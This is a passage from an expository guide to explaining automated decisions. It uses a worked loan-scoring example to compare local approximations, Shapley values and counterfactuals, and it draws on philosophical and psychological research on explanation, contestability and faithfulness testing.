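Each z is an altered version of the application, and its weight is π(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²). If σ is 1, a version at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of only 0.02. By choosing σ, the analyst decides how large the neighbourhood is. (Ribeiro and his co-authors switch words or patches of an image on and off. For a loan it is simpler to vary the numbers themselves.)

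In a small neighbourhood around the applicant, the fit is

approximate score = 40 + income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments

An extra thousand of income adds 1 point, an extra thousand of debt subtracts 3, and an extra missed payment subtracts 10. For the applicant's figures, this gives 40 + 40 − 30 − 20 = 30, which is correct.

The constant here is 40, but it was 20 in the real formula. The higher constant makes up for the slopes counting the joint 20 points twice, once under debt and once under missed payments. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, advises analysts to always check the constant, because it can account for the most important part of what happens near a case. An applicant who received only the three slopes would not know about the double count.

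If only one figure changes, this approximation is exact, because the loan formula is linear in each input when the others are fixed. If debt and missed payments both change, it is too high by (debt − 10) × (missed payments − 2). For example, for a person with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, the approximation predicts 65, but the true score is 55. The lender would approve this person at either score. With an income of 30, the approximation would predict 55 but the true score would be 45, so a person who relied on the approximation would apply and be turned down.

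#### The size of the neighbourhood

The slopes also depend on which altered versions the analyst uses. Suppose the analyst keeps income at 40 and fits a line, with equal weights, to four versions that combine a debt of 5 or 10 with 0 or 2 missed payments. The best fit subtracts 2 points per unit of debt and 7.5 per missed payment. It accounts for 93% of the variation in the four scores, but it predicts 47.5 for a person with a debt of 10 and no missed payments, whom the lender would approve with a score of exactly 50.

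With more complicated models, the choice of neighbourhood can even reverse the direction of an effect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, drew a wavy curve with a single input and fitted straight lines to it at the same point but over different ranges. Some lines sloped up and others down. For an imagined person who wanted a score of −10 or lower, an input of −2.5 would be enough according to one of the lines, but the true score there was 91.5.

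Hall tried LIME on a model trained on simulated data and compared the model's output with LIME's approximation for a low, a middling and a high prediction. For the middling case, the model's output was 0.30 and the approximation's was 0.47. The approximations accounted for 72%, 57% and 40% of the variation around the three cases. In the high case, LIME assigned the largest contribution to an input that was pure noise, though Hall notes that the model may have been at fault. He recommends always reporting how well the approximation fits. Ribeiro and colleagues had also suggested this, and acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model curves sharply even close to the case. Readers can reasonably discard an explanation that fits poorly, but the four-version example shows that they need more than a good fit to trust one.

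### Approximations as scientific models

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that approximations like these resemble scientific models more than explanations. They cite the statistician George Box's maxim that "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Like Newtonian physics, the approximate score formula is useful despite being false in places. It doesn't accurately describe how the lender scores people, but it gives the right answer for many of the changes an applicant might ask about.

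To say where such a model can be trusted, Mittelstadt and his co-authors borrow three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A positive analogy is a property of the model that matches the thing modelled, a negative analogy is one that doesn't match, and a neutral analogy is one that nobody has checked. In the approximate score formula:

- The slope for income is a positive analogy, since an extra thousand of income adds 1 point in the lender's model too.
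- The fixed slope for debt is a negative analogy, since the true cost of debt depends on missed payments.
- If the lender's model were a black box and the analyst had tried only incomes between 30 and 50, the slope at an income of 90 would be a neutral analogy.

We can calculate the approximation's error for any input to the loan model, so we never have to suspend judgment about its accuracy. With a large model, nobody will have tried most of the possible inputs. Mittelstadt and his co-authors therefore want anyone who explains a decision with an approximation to tell the people affected what its limits are, which range of cases it covers and why the analyst chose that range. For the refused applicant, one sentence would be enough: "These figures hold if you change your debt or your payment record, but not both." A model with hundreds of interacting inputs would probably need a much longer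 warning.

The analyst could avoid the warning by adding a term for debt × missed payments, which would make the approximation right for everyone but harder to read. Mittelstadt describes this as a trade-off between how much insight an approximation offers, how simple it is and how many cases it covers.

An approximation, like a scientific model, can yield true statements. For example, "With your debt of 10, each missed payment cost you 10 points" is true, and an analyst could have got it from the fitted slopes. But to know that it is true, the analyst has to know that this slope is one of the positive analogies.

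### Dividing the difference with Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to models under the name SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between two outputs among the model's inputs.

The analyst needs somebody to compare the applicant with, called the reference or baseline. Starting from the reference's figures, the analyst swaps in the applicant's figures one at a time and notes how much the score changes at each swap. Because the changes can depend on the order of the swaps, the analyst goes through every possible order and takes the average. For input j, this comes to

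φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs the analyst has already swapped, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score after those swaps. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The factorial fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

Suppose the reference is an approved applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, who scored 65. The refused applicant scored 35 points less. Changing the income to the refused applicant's lowers the score by 10 points in any order. If debt changes before missed payments, the rise from 5 to 10 lowers the score by 5 points, and the two missed payments then lower it by 20. If missed payments change first, they lower the score by 10 points, and the larger debt then lowers it by 15. Averaging over the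 orders gives Shapley values of −10 for income, −10 for debt and −15 for missed payments, which add up to −35.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the difference has a certain set of desirable properties. One is that the shares add up to the whole difference, so no constant is needed to correct for double counting. But their result does not determine which reference the analyst should use.

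#### The choice of reference

The table gives the Shapley values for the same refusal against four references.

| Reference | Reference's score | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 5, no missed payments | 65 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Income 40, debt 2, 2 missed payments | 54 | 0 | −24 | 0 |
| Income 40, debt 10, no missed payments | 50 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| All three figures zero | 20 | +40 | −20 | −10 |

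Every row is correct. The person who scored 54 had also missed two payments, so those payments can't explain why the lender approved that person and refused the applicant, and debt accounts for all 24 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists an all-zero reference among the common choices. That reference makes little sense for a loan, because the lender would refuse a person with no income, and the applicant didn't ask why they scored higher than that person.

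Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit data to measure how much the reference group matters. They compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. Switching from a general sample of such people to those most similar to the applicant changed the main reason for the refusal in 32% of cases. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks built into the simulation changed it in only about 7%. Even a lender with a very accurate model could therefore give a different reason depending on its choice of reference group, which the applicant never sees.

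In one of their cases, which they picked because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. People in the general sample also used 53% on average, but only about half had any overdue account, so the overdue account came out as the main reason. The more similar people had all been overdue too but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the main reason.

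Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the reference for American refusal notices should be close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. The official interpretation of Regulation B also supports this, since one of its comparisons is with applicants who only just passed.

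Their argument rules out the all-zero reference and counts against using the applicant who scored 65. It doesn't settle which reference to use, because the references that scored 54 and 50 are both near the threshold, yet one attributes the refusal entirely to debt and the other entirely to missed payments. A lender that could choose a new reference for each applicant could usually give whichever reason it found most convenient. It would be safer to set a rule for choosing references before refusing any applicants.

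#### Joint effects and absent inputs

Shapley values divide joint effects among the features, which can hide a useful change. In the comparison with the applicant who scored 65, income and debt are each assigned a loss of 10 points. But lowering only the debt, to 5, would raise the refused applicant's score by 15, while changing only the income, to 50, would raise it by 10.

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, this changes the notice. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives 2 units each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 units. If the entry for credit use were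 wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

They don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. That rule fails when either of two facts is enough for a penalty, as with the applicant who was both under 21 and short of points. They leave the task of justifying the Shapley ranking to whoever uses it.

An analyst also has to decide how to treat an absent input. The calculations above replace it with the reference's value. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, averaging the model's output over people with the same values for the known inputs. The two methods agree in general only if the inputs are statistically independent. For example, the formula doesn't use the applicant's postcode, so the postcode always gets zero blame when the reference's value is filled in, but averaging can give it some blame if it is correlated with income.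 Zero is the better answer to a question about what the lender's model used.

Exact Shapley values also require many runs of the model, one for every combination of swapped and unswapped inputs. Three inputs take 8 runs, and thirty take more than a billion. In practice, software tests a sample of the combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### Searching for a counterfactual

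Wachter and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't divide the score at all. It searches for an application as close as possible to the real one that would have had a different result. The search looks for the altered figures x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x stands for the applicant's real figures and y′ for the desired score, here 50. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score, and d(x, x′) is a penalty for changing the application. The computer solves for x′, increases λ so that missing the score matters more, and repeats until the result is close enough. Starting the search from several random points can turn up several answers.

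For the refused applicant, three answers change a single figure:

- no missed payments, with the same income and debt;
- an income of 60, with the same debt and missed payments;
- a debt of about 3.3, with the same income and missed payments.

Each brings the score to 50. Unlike predictions from a fitted line, these come from the lender's own model, so no approximation error enters.

#### Which change is the smallest?

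The nearest counterfactual depends on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and her co-authors suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely input k varies. It is the median of people's distances from the median value of k. Dividing a change in k by MADₖ makes the change count for less if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, and such answers are easier to put in a letter.

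If the analyst doesn't divide by anything, the three answers lie at distances of 2 for missed payments, 20 for income and about 6.7 for debt, so the clean payment record is nearest. If the median absolute deviations are 1 for missed payments, 10 for income and 5 for debt, dividing by them changes the distances to 2, 2 and about 1.3, so the smaller debt is nearest. A lender that sent only the nearest counterfactual would then send a different letter for the same model, applicant and decision.

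Wachter and her co-authors compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. With a plain squared distance, the search produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced impossible earlier grades, including a negative one. The weighted distance eliminated the impossible grades. One student's explanation was then, in effect, that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

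This was evidence that the network treated that student differently because of race. A counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that race had no effect, since it describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. In the same experiment, race never appeared in the explanations for white students.

#### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual describes only one alternative application, so Mittelstadt and his co-authors think its main risk is irrelevance. If the lender mentions only the income of 60, the applicant learns nothing about the missed payments and can't discover that the file is wrong. Wachter and her co-authors recommend giving several different counterfactuals and considering which facts the applicant can change.

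The search also changes inputs without checking whether they could change separately in real life. It can propose a clean payment record with no extra borrowing, even if the applicant could have kept up the payments only by borrowing more. Wachter and her co-authors defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their files for mistakes, and it is reasonable to treat mistakes in different entries as independent. This is a good defence when an applicant disputes the payment record, but it doesn't show that an applicant could realistically follow the advice "reduce your debt to 3.3".

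### When the methods disagree

Some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. If an applicant and a reference differ in income, debt and missed payments, there are eight ways to mix their figures, each with its own score. A linear formula has only four numbers to set (a constant and three weights), so it generally can't match all eight scores. Mittelstadt and his co-authors describe LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT (a method for neural networks) as different ways of deciding which mixtures matter most.

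The applicant who scored 65 is a convenient test case. If an analyst looks only at mixtures one change away from the refused applicant, as Mittelstadt and his co-authors say DeepLIFT does, the weights are −10 for income, −15 for debt and −20 for missed payments. These add up to −45, but the real difference is −35. The Shapley values are −10, −10 and −15. LIME's result depends on the neighbourhood. Weighting all eight mixtures equally gives the Shapley values, and as the neighbourhood shrinks the numbers approach −10, −15 and −20. The arithmetic is correct in every case, and Mittelstadt and his co-authors see no prior reason to prefer one weighting.

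#### Evidence from practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named such conflicts the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods, and instead looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

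Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four data sets. On a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because it had 20 inputs instead of 7. But on photographs divided into large regions, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

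They also asked a group of practitioners and researchers how they dealt with disagreement between explanations at work. Of the 14 who had encountered it, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve it. Only two proposed a measurement, such as how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small to describe the profession, but it suggests that some applicants' explanations depended on an analyst's personal preference.

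A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposed training models so that explanation methods agree. This could make analysts' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Because the training changes the model, it also doesn't help explain a decision the lender has already made.

More recent work has looked at smaller choices, such as a data engineer's decision to sort a continuous input like age into bands. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested the effect of this decision. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45–94% of cases the SHAP values changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's explanations seemed to shift less, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when Patel reran LIME on the same case. In four of the six conditions, the change in LIME's figure for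 age was no larger than this random variation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found LIME less stable than SHAP, and slower than the versions of SHAP made for particular kinds of model.

Explanations can differ between models as well as between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions, and the explanations could still disagree. So a lender can't explain a refusal by analysing a more convenient model that would also have refused the applicant.

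Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. This seems right when the methods use different references or neighbourhoods, because they then measure different things. But if two methods use the same reference and the same definition of an absent input, and both are meant to compute Shapley values, a large disagreement points to an error, such as too few samples. Analysts therefore need to record these choices along with the results.

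### Matching the method to the person asking

The refused applicant usually benefits most from more than one counterfactual. The one about missed payments helps them dispute the file, and the one about income helps them apply again. Neither requires them to know where an approximation stops being accurate, and the Court of Justice suggested that statements of this kind could be enough for CK.

American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so they need a ranking of factors, which a set of counterfactuals doesn't directly provide. Shapley values with a reference near the approval threshold suit this task fairly well. Their averaging can hide joint effects, so a lender can also change each factor alone to check whether the list omits an important one.

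A loan officer can use the local approximation to answer follow-up questions. For example, if one of the two missed payments was the bank's fault, the approximation shows that removing it would raise the score by 10, to 40, and the loan would still be refused. This works only if the officer knows not to use the same slopes when the debt has changed too. An officer who can rerun the model doesn't need the approximation for this.

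Developers can use rougher methods because they can test what the methods suggest. Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in the atheism class. Similarly, a local approximation for the customer whose missing payment history was coded as 99 would show each extra thousand of debt subtracting 100 points. A developer would see at once that something was wrong, even if the approximation was useless for customers with slightly different data.

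A regulator or court that can examine the formula, with an expert's help if necessary, should do so, because the formula covers every applicant and doesn't depend on a choice of reference or distance. If the formula is too large to read, explanations of single refusals are a poor substitute for comparing results across groups, as Wachter and her co-authors acknowledge. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is still a good reason to begin an investigation. The regulator can also ask how the lender chose its references, neighbourhoods and distances, and repeat the analysis with different ones to see whether the stated reasons change.

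## Turn the method's output into an answer to the question asked

The analyst now has a correct formula, set of slopes, table of Shapley values and three counterfactuals for the refused applicant. Somebody still has to decide which of these answer the applicant's question and how to word them. People make such choices whenever they explain things to one another, and psychologists and philosophers have studied how.

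*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed this research for computer scientists. Miller thought most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Mittelstadt and colleagues based their proposals on three of his findings. Everyday explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are selective, because people expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. They are also social, because what a person says depends on what they think the listener already believes.

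A fourth finding of Miller's review is that people want causes more than statistics. In his example, a student who asks why they got only 50% in an exam would not be satisfied to hear that most students scored about 50%. Telling the applicant "We refuse most people with files like yours" would be no better.

### Why this rather than that

Miller gives the example of Elizabeth opening a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed. But it doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated and expect the listener to guess it.

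The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller quotes, held that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?" P is the applicant's refusal, and Q is the neighbour's refusal, which didn't happen. If the neighbour has the same income and debt but no missed payments, the applicant's two missed payments meet the condition, because they helped cause the refusal. The applicant's debt of 10 also helped cause it, but doesn't meet the condition because the neighbour owes 10 too. If the neighbour had also missed two payments but owed only 2, the answer would be the debt.

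An analyst who picks a reference for a Shapley calculation is choosing a neighbour of this kind, and is partly guessing which comparison the applicant has in mind. Lipton also thought that a contrastive question makes sense only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, since otherwise we don't know where to begin answering it. That is another reason to reject the all-zero reference.

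Chin-Parker and Cantelon found some experimental support for the role of contrast. They showed people robots from different categories, and asked some to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained concentrated on the features that set one category apart from another.

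This doesn't show that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, think people who ask out of curiosity may simply want to know how something came about. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks older theories could handle them even if they were. The dispute matters little to a lender, because a refused applicant nearly always has some kind of approval in mind, though it may not be the obvious one. The applicant might mean, "Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year?" If the lender has since raised its threshold from 30 to 50, nothing in the applicant's file would answer that question.

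### How people choose among causes

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Cheng and Novick (1991) observe that accident investigators are unlikely to blame a plane crash on gravity. They would name something like a faulty part or a pilot's error. According to one theory that Miller reviews, people choose abnormal causes, and gravity acts on every flight.

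Kahneman and Tversky studied a related habit with a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left work early. Participants imagined they were his relatives and completed a sentence that began "if only". They more often changed the route when it was unusual, and the time when he had left early.

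In a second study, participants imagined that they belonged to the truck driver's family. They now tended to change what the driver had done.

An "if only" sentence shows what people wish had been different, which may not be the explanation they would accept. Still, the second study suggests a problem for lenders. The missed payments and the threshold of 50 both contributed to the refusal. A lender writing the letter to explain its decision will naturally think of the payments the applicant missed, but the applicant may think first of the threshold the lender set.

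### What the listener already knows

Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as another participant. They had been told that this listener knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants tended to choose a cause that they thought the listener didn't know.

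Adding facts the listener doesn't need can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts about him. Compared with participants who knew only his hours, they predicted better grades when he studied 3 hours and worse grades when he studied 31. The researchers thought people had assumed the extra facts were relevant, as facts usually are in conversation. In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been picked at random, and the effect disappeared.

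A refusal letter that listed a dozen factors might therefore lead the applicant to underrate the two that decided the outcome. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were predicting grades, not reading explanations. Most of the other studies in Miller's review concern how people explain human behaviour or ordinary events. He expects people to want the same kind of explanation from AI, which is plausible, but these studies didn't test it.

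### The parts of a why-question

To choose the right facts, the lender needs to know exactly what the applicant is asking. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three parts:

- the topic, which is the fact that needs explaining;
- the contrast class, which is a set of possibilities that includes the topic and its alternatives;
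- the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants.

The same words can express different questions because the context supplies the last two parts. We can answer "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. The topic is the same, but the first answer gives a mechanism and the second a function. Likewise, "Why do missed payments multiply the debt?" could be about the arithmetic or the lender's aim.

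On this account, an answer of the form "because A" implies that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that A is both true and relevant. Some questions therefore need a correction rather than an answer. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused them but approved their brother. If the lender refused both, it should say so instead of searching the files for a difference.

#### Can anything be relevant?

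In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997, first published in 1987), Salmon and Kitcher object that van Fraassen's theory lets almost anything count as an explanation. It puts no limits on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements we can invent a relation that makes one relevant to the other. Their example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "astral influence", a made-up relation under which the positions of the stars and planets explain when a person died.

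Van Fraassen could reply that the context includes current science, which rules out astral influence. But the Encyclopedia points out that the theory would then amount to little more than the claim that a scientific explanation is whatever current science accepts as one. It would not help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen and argues that Salmon and Kitcher misunderstand the role of context.

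The objection is less serious when the question is why a model gave a certain output, because an analyst can test whether a fact is relevant by changing it and running the model again. The position of Mars, for example, makes no difference to the loan score. Several facts will pass this test, and the lender can then choose which to mention based on the applicant's interests. This approach uses van Fraassen's account to describe the question and Woodward's idea of an intervention to test the answer.

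Van Fraassen also suggests ways to judge an answer, though he is less confident about this part of his theory. We can ask how likely the answer is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the last with a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. Men and women had about the same chance of admission within each department, but women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. If Janet applied in history and was rejected, "because she applied in history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman", since once we know her department, knowing her sex doesn't help us predict whether she got in.

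### Correct, complete and good explanations

Philosophers such as Hempel wanted to know what makes an explanation correct. They treated whether a particular audience finds it helpful as a separate question and left it out of their theories. Achinstein, who distinguishes correct explanations from good ones, and van Fraassen both thought a theory of explanation had to take the audience into account.

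The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between a correct explanation and a good one with the example of why the sun bends starlight. The equations of general relativity explain this correctly, and a trained physicist may learn a great deal from them, but they aren't a good explanation for a layperson who can't follow them.

A good explanation can also be partial in Ruben's sense. For example, many applicants would find "because you missed two payments" more useful than the whole formula.

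People's sense of what makes a good explanation can also mislead them. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight, felt tired and had nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. That may have been sensible, because three separate causes are unlikely to occur together if each is about as likely as a pregnancy. Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which the separate causes were jointly more likely than the single one, and she told some participants how common each disease was. The preference for a single cause weakened but didn't disappear. A lender should therefore be wary of choosing whichever letter its customers find most convincing.

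### One refusal, three answers

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan when it could have approved it, and the relevant facts are those the applicant can dispute or change. The lender could write:

"We refused your application because our records show two missed payments. If you had missed none, we would have approved it. With two missed payments and the same debt, you would have needed an income of 60 to be approved. If the records are wrong, you can tell us and we will check them."

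This leaves out the formula, the score and how debt affects it. The applicant doesn't need the formula to dispute the payment record. Leaving out the effect of debt is riskier, because someone who earned 60 but borrowed another 5 before applying again would score only 20 + 60 − 15 × 3 = 35. The words "with the same debt" are there to prevent that mistake. (An American lender would probably have to name the debt as a reason as well.)

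An auditor might ask whether the lender refused this applicant under its normal rules or for some other reason:

"The applicant scored 20 + 40 − 10 × 3 = 30 and needed 50. We applied the same formula and threshold to everyone who applied that month. No employee changed the result."

The lender has left out what the applicant could have done to get the loan, but the auditor can work that out from the formula. It has also left out how it arrived at the formula and how often it refuses different groups. These last two omissions are acceptable only because the auditor asked about one decision. An auditor who asked whether the formula was fair would need that information.

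A developer wants to know whether the score is right or the result of a fault:

"Multiplying the debt by the number of missed payments took 20 points off this score. The deduction has no upper limit, so a wrong entry for missed payments can drastically lower the score of anyone with debts. The entry here is 2, which is a real count and not the code 99."

The developer doesn't learn the applicant's name or the threshold. The name would disclose personal data without helping the check, and the threshold doesn't affect how the model calculates the score. The developer also doesn't learn whether the two payments were really missed, which is a question for whoever supplied the record.

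The three answers are consistent because each follows from the same file and formula. The lender can therefore check the wording of its letter to the applicant against the auditor's answer. If the two contradict each other, something in the letter is wrong.

### How a true answer can mislead

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested counterfactuals on a network that predicted law students' grades, and found that it treated at least one student differently because of race. Suppose a law school admitted applicants with a model that had the same defect, accepting white applicants who score at least 34 on the entrance exam and Black applicants who score at least 38.

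The school rejects a Black applicant who scored 35. It writes, "If you had scored 38, we would have admitted you." This is true, short and useful to someone who plans to retake the exam. It also satisfies Lipton's condition, because the low score was a cause of the rejection and a score of 38 is missing from the applicant's history. But the school would have admitted a white applicant with the same score. The applicant will probably conclude that they should have studied harder, and will see no reason to complain.

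Janet's case is the reverse. "Because she is a woman" suggests discrimination by departments that treated men and women alike, whereas the law school's answer hides discrimination that did take place. A reader can't detect either mistake from the answer alone.

Sending several counterfactuals helps only if the school includes the one about race. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can choose explanations that discourage people from questioning a decision, for example by attributing it to something that sounds acceptable, such as a postcode or "leadership", when this stands in for a legally protected characteristic. The risk is greatest when the explainer's purpose is to win people's trust. Miller suggests that, for this purpose, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better. A lender should not act on this suggestion, and a European lender legally cannot,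 because the law requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied.

### Letting people argue back

To reduce these risks, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that explanations should let people debate and contest whether a decision is justified. They draw on Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements in explanations back up a claim. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the hot water to someone who knows it is hot, but to someone who doubts it, the sentence is an argument that the water must be hot. Similarly, "because you missed two payments" explains the loan refusal to an applicant who accepts the payment record. If the applicant says they made both payments, the lender has to give evidence for its claim that they didn't.

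Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Biran and McKeown's distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes how the system arrived at its prediction, while a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. The applicant might accept the payment record and still ask why two missed payments should triple the weight of a debt. No explanation method can answer that. The lender would need evidence about how past borrowers repaid, and someone would have to defend the formula.

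The law-school case shows that a right to argue isn't enough if people can argue only about what they have been told. The rejected applicant needs to be able to ask, "Would you have admitted me if I were white?" and get a true answer. So someone has to be able to rerun the model months later to answer a question the school didn't expect and might not want to answer.

That depends on which records the organisation has kept. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out which records AI systems should keep, and that these should help people find errors such as wrong classifications and inaccurate input data. The invented lender would probably need at least the following records to answer the likely challenges.

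| What the applicant might say | What the lender would need to have kept |
|---|---|
| "I made those payments." | Who reported the missed payments, and when |
| "Would you have approved me if this fact were different?" | The applicant's figures and a working copy of the model as it was that day |
| "Why did you compare me with that person?" | The reference or distance measure the analyst used, and the reason for choosing it |
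| "Why should missed payments count for so much?" | The evidence behind the formula, and the name of whoever approved it |
| "You gave me a different reason last month." | Copies of every explanation the lender has sent |

The last row has a parallel in formal models of dialogue. Arioua and Croitoru, who build on the philosopher Douglas Walton's work, keep one list of the claims each party has committed to and another of what each already understands. The lists stop an explainer from defending a claim by appeal to the claim itself. Walton also saw that a person could keep asking "why?" forever, so his rules allow either side to end the exchange for practical reasons. A lender with thousands of refusals would need a similar rule, but could misuse it to avoid an awkward question. This is one reason applicants should be able to take a dispute to a regulator or a court.

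Better records would settle whether the applicant missed the payments and whether the model used them, but not whether it is right to count a debt three times because of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Reuben Binns, who argues that people can legitimately disagree about the standards automated decisions should meet, and that resolving such disagreements may take a democratic process.

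## Check that the explanation is true of the model

The lender's letter says the refused applicant would have been approved with a clean payment record. Anyone with a working copy of the model can confirm this by rerunning it with no missed payments. Most models are larger, which makes their explanations harder to check.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Mittelstadt applies the term to approximation models and notes that a high-fidelity approximation reproduces the original model's errors as well as its accurate predictions. For example, the customer whose missing payment history was entered as 99 scored −940. "This customer is a safe borrower" may be true of the customer, but an explanation of the model has to account for the absurd score. Researchers who study language models usually call this property faithfulness. They contrast it with plausibility,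 which is how convincing an explanation sounds.

We can check an explanation of the loan model against its formula. Nobody can do that with a large network, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Predict what the model will do next

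An explanation that is true of a model should help people predict the model's outputs for other inputs. To test the lender's letter, we could show two groups of people the refusal, give only one group the letter, and ask both which of several altered applications the lender would approve. We need the group without the letter because most people would guess without it that missing fewer payments helps.

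Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this comparison into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If people predict 70% of decisions correctly without the letter and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which means the letter removed 30% of their errors. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled people.

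The result depends on which new cases the tester picks. If the tester changed only one figure at a time, the local approximation of the loan formula would pass every test, because it goes wrong only when debt and missed payments both change. Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real records that differed in up to two features. They also avoided very different cases, because predicting those requires knowing what else the model has learned, and an explanation of one decision can't be expected to cover that.

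### Change the factor the explanation cites

If an explanation cites a factor, changing that factor should usually change the model's output. Changing a factor the explanation leaves out shows whether it mattered too. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this test for images, which starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores its parts in order of the importance the explanation assigns them. If the ranking is right, the model's output should quickly approach its output for the original photograph.

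A factor can fail this test and still be a real cause, as with the applicant who was both under 21 and short of points. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. If part of a photograph is covered up, the model may respond to how unusual the image looks rather than to the loss of what was underneath.

### Randomise the model

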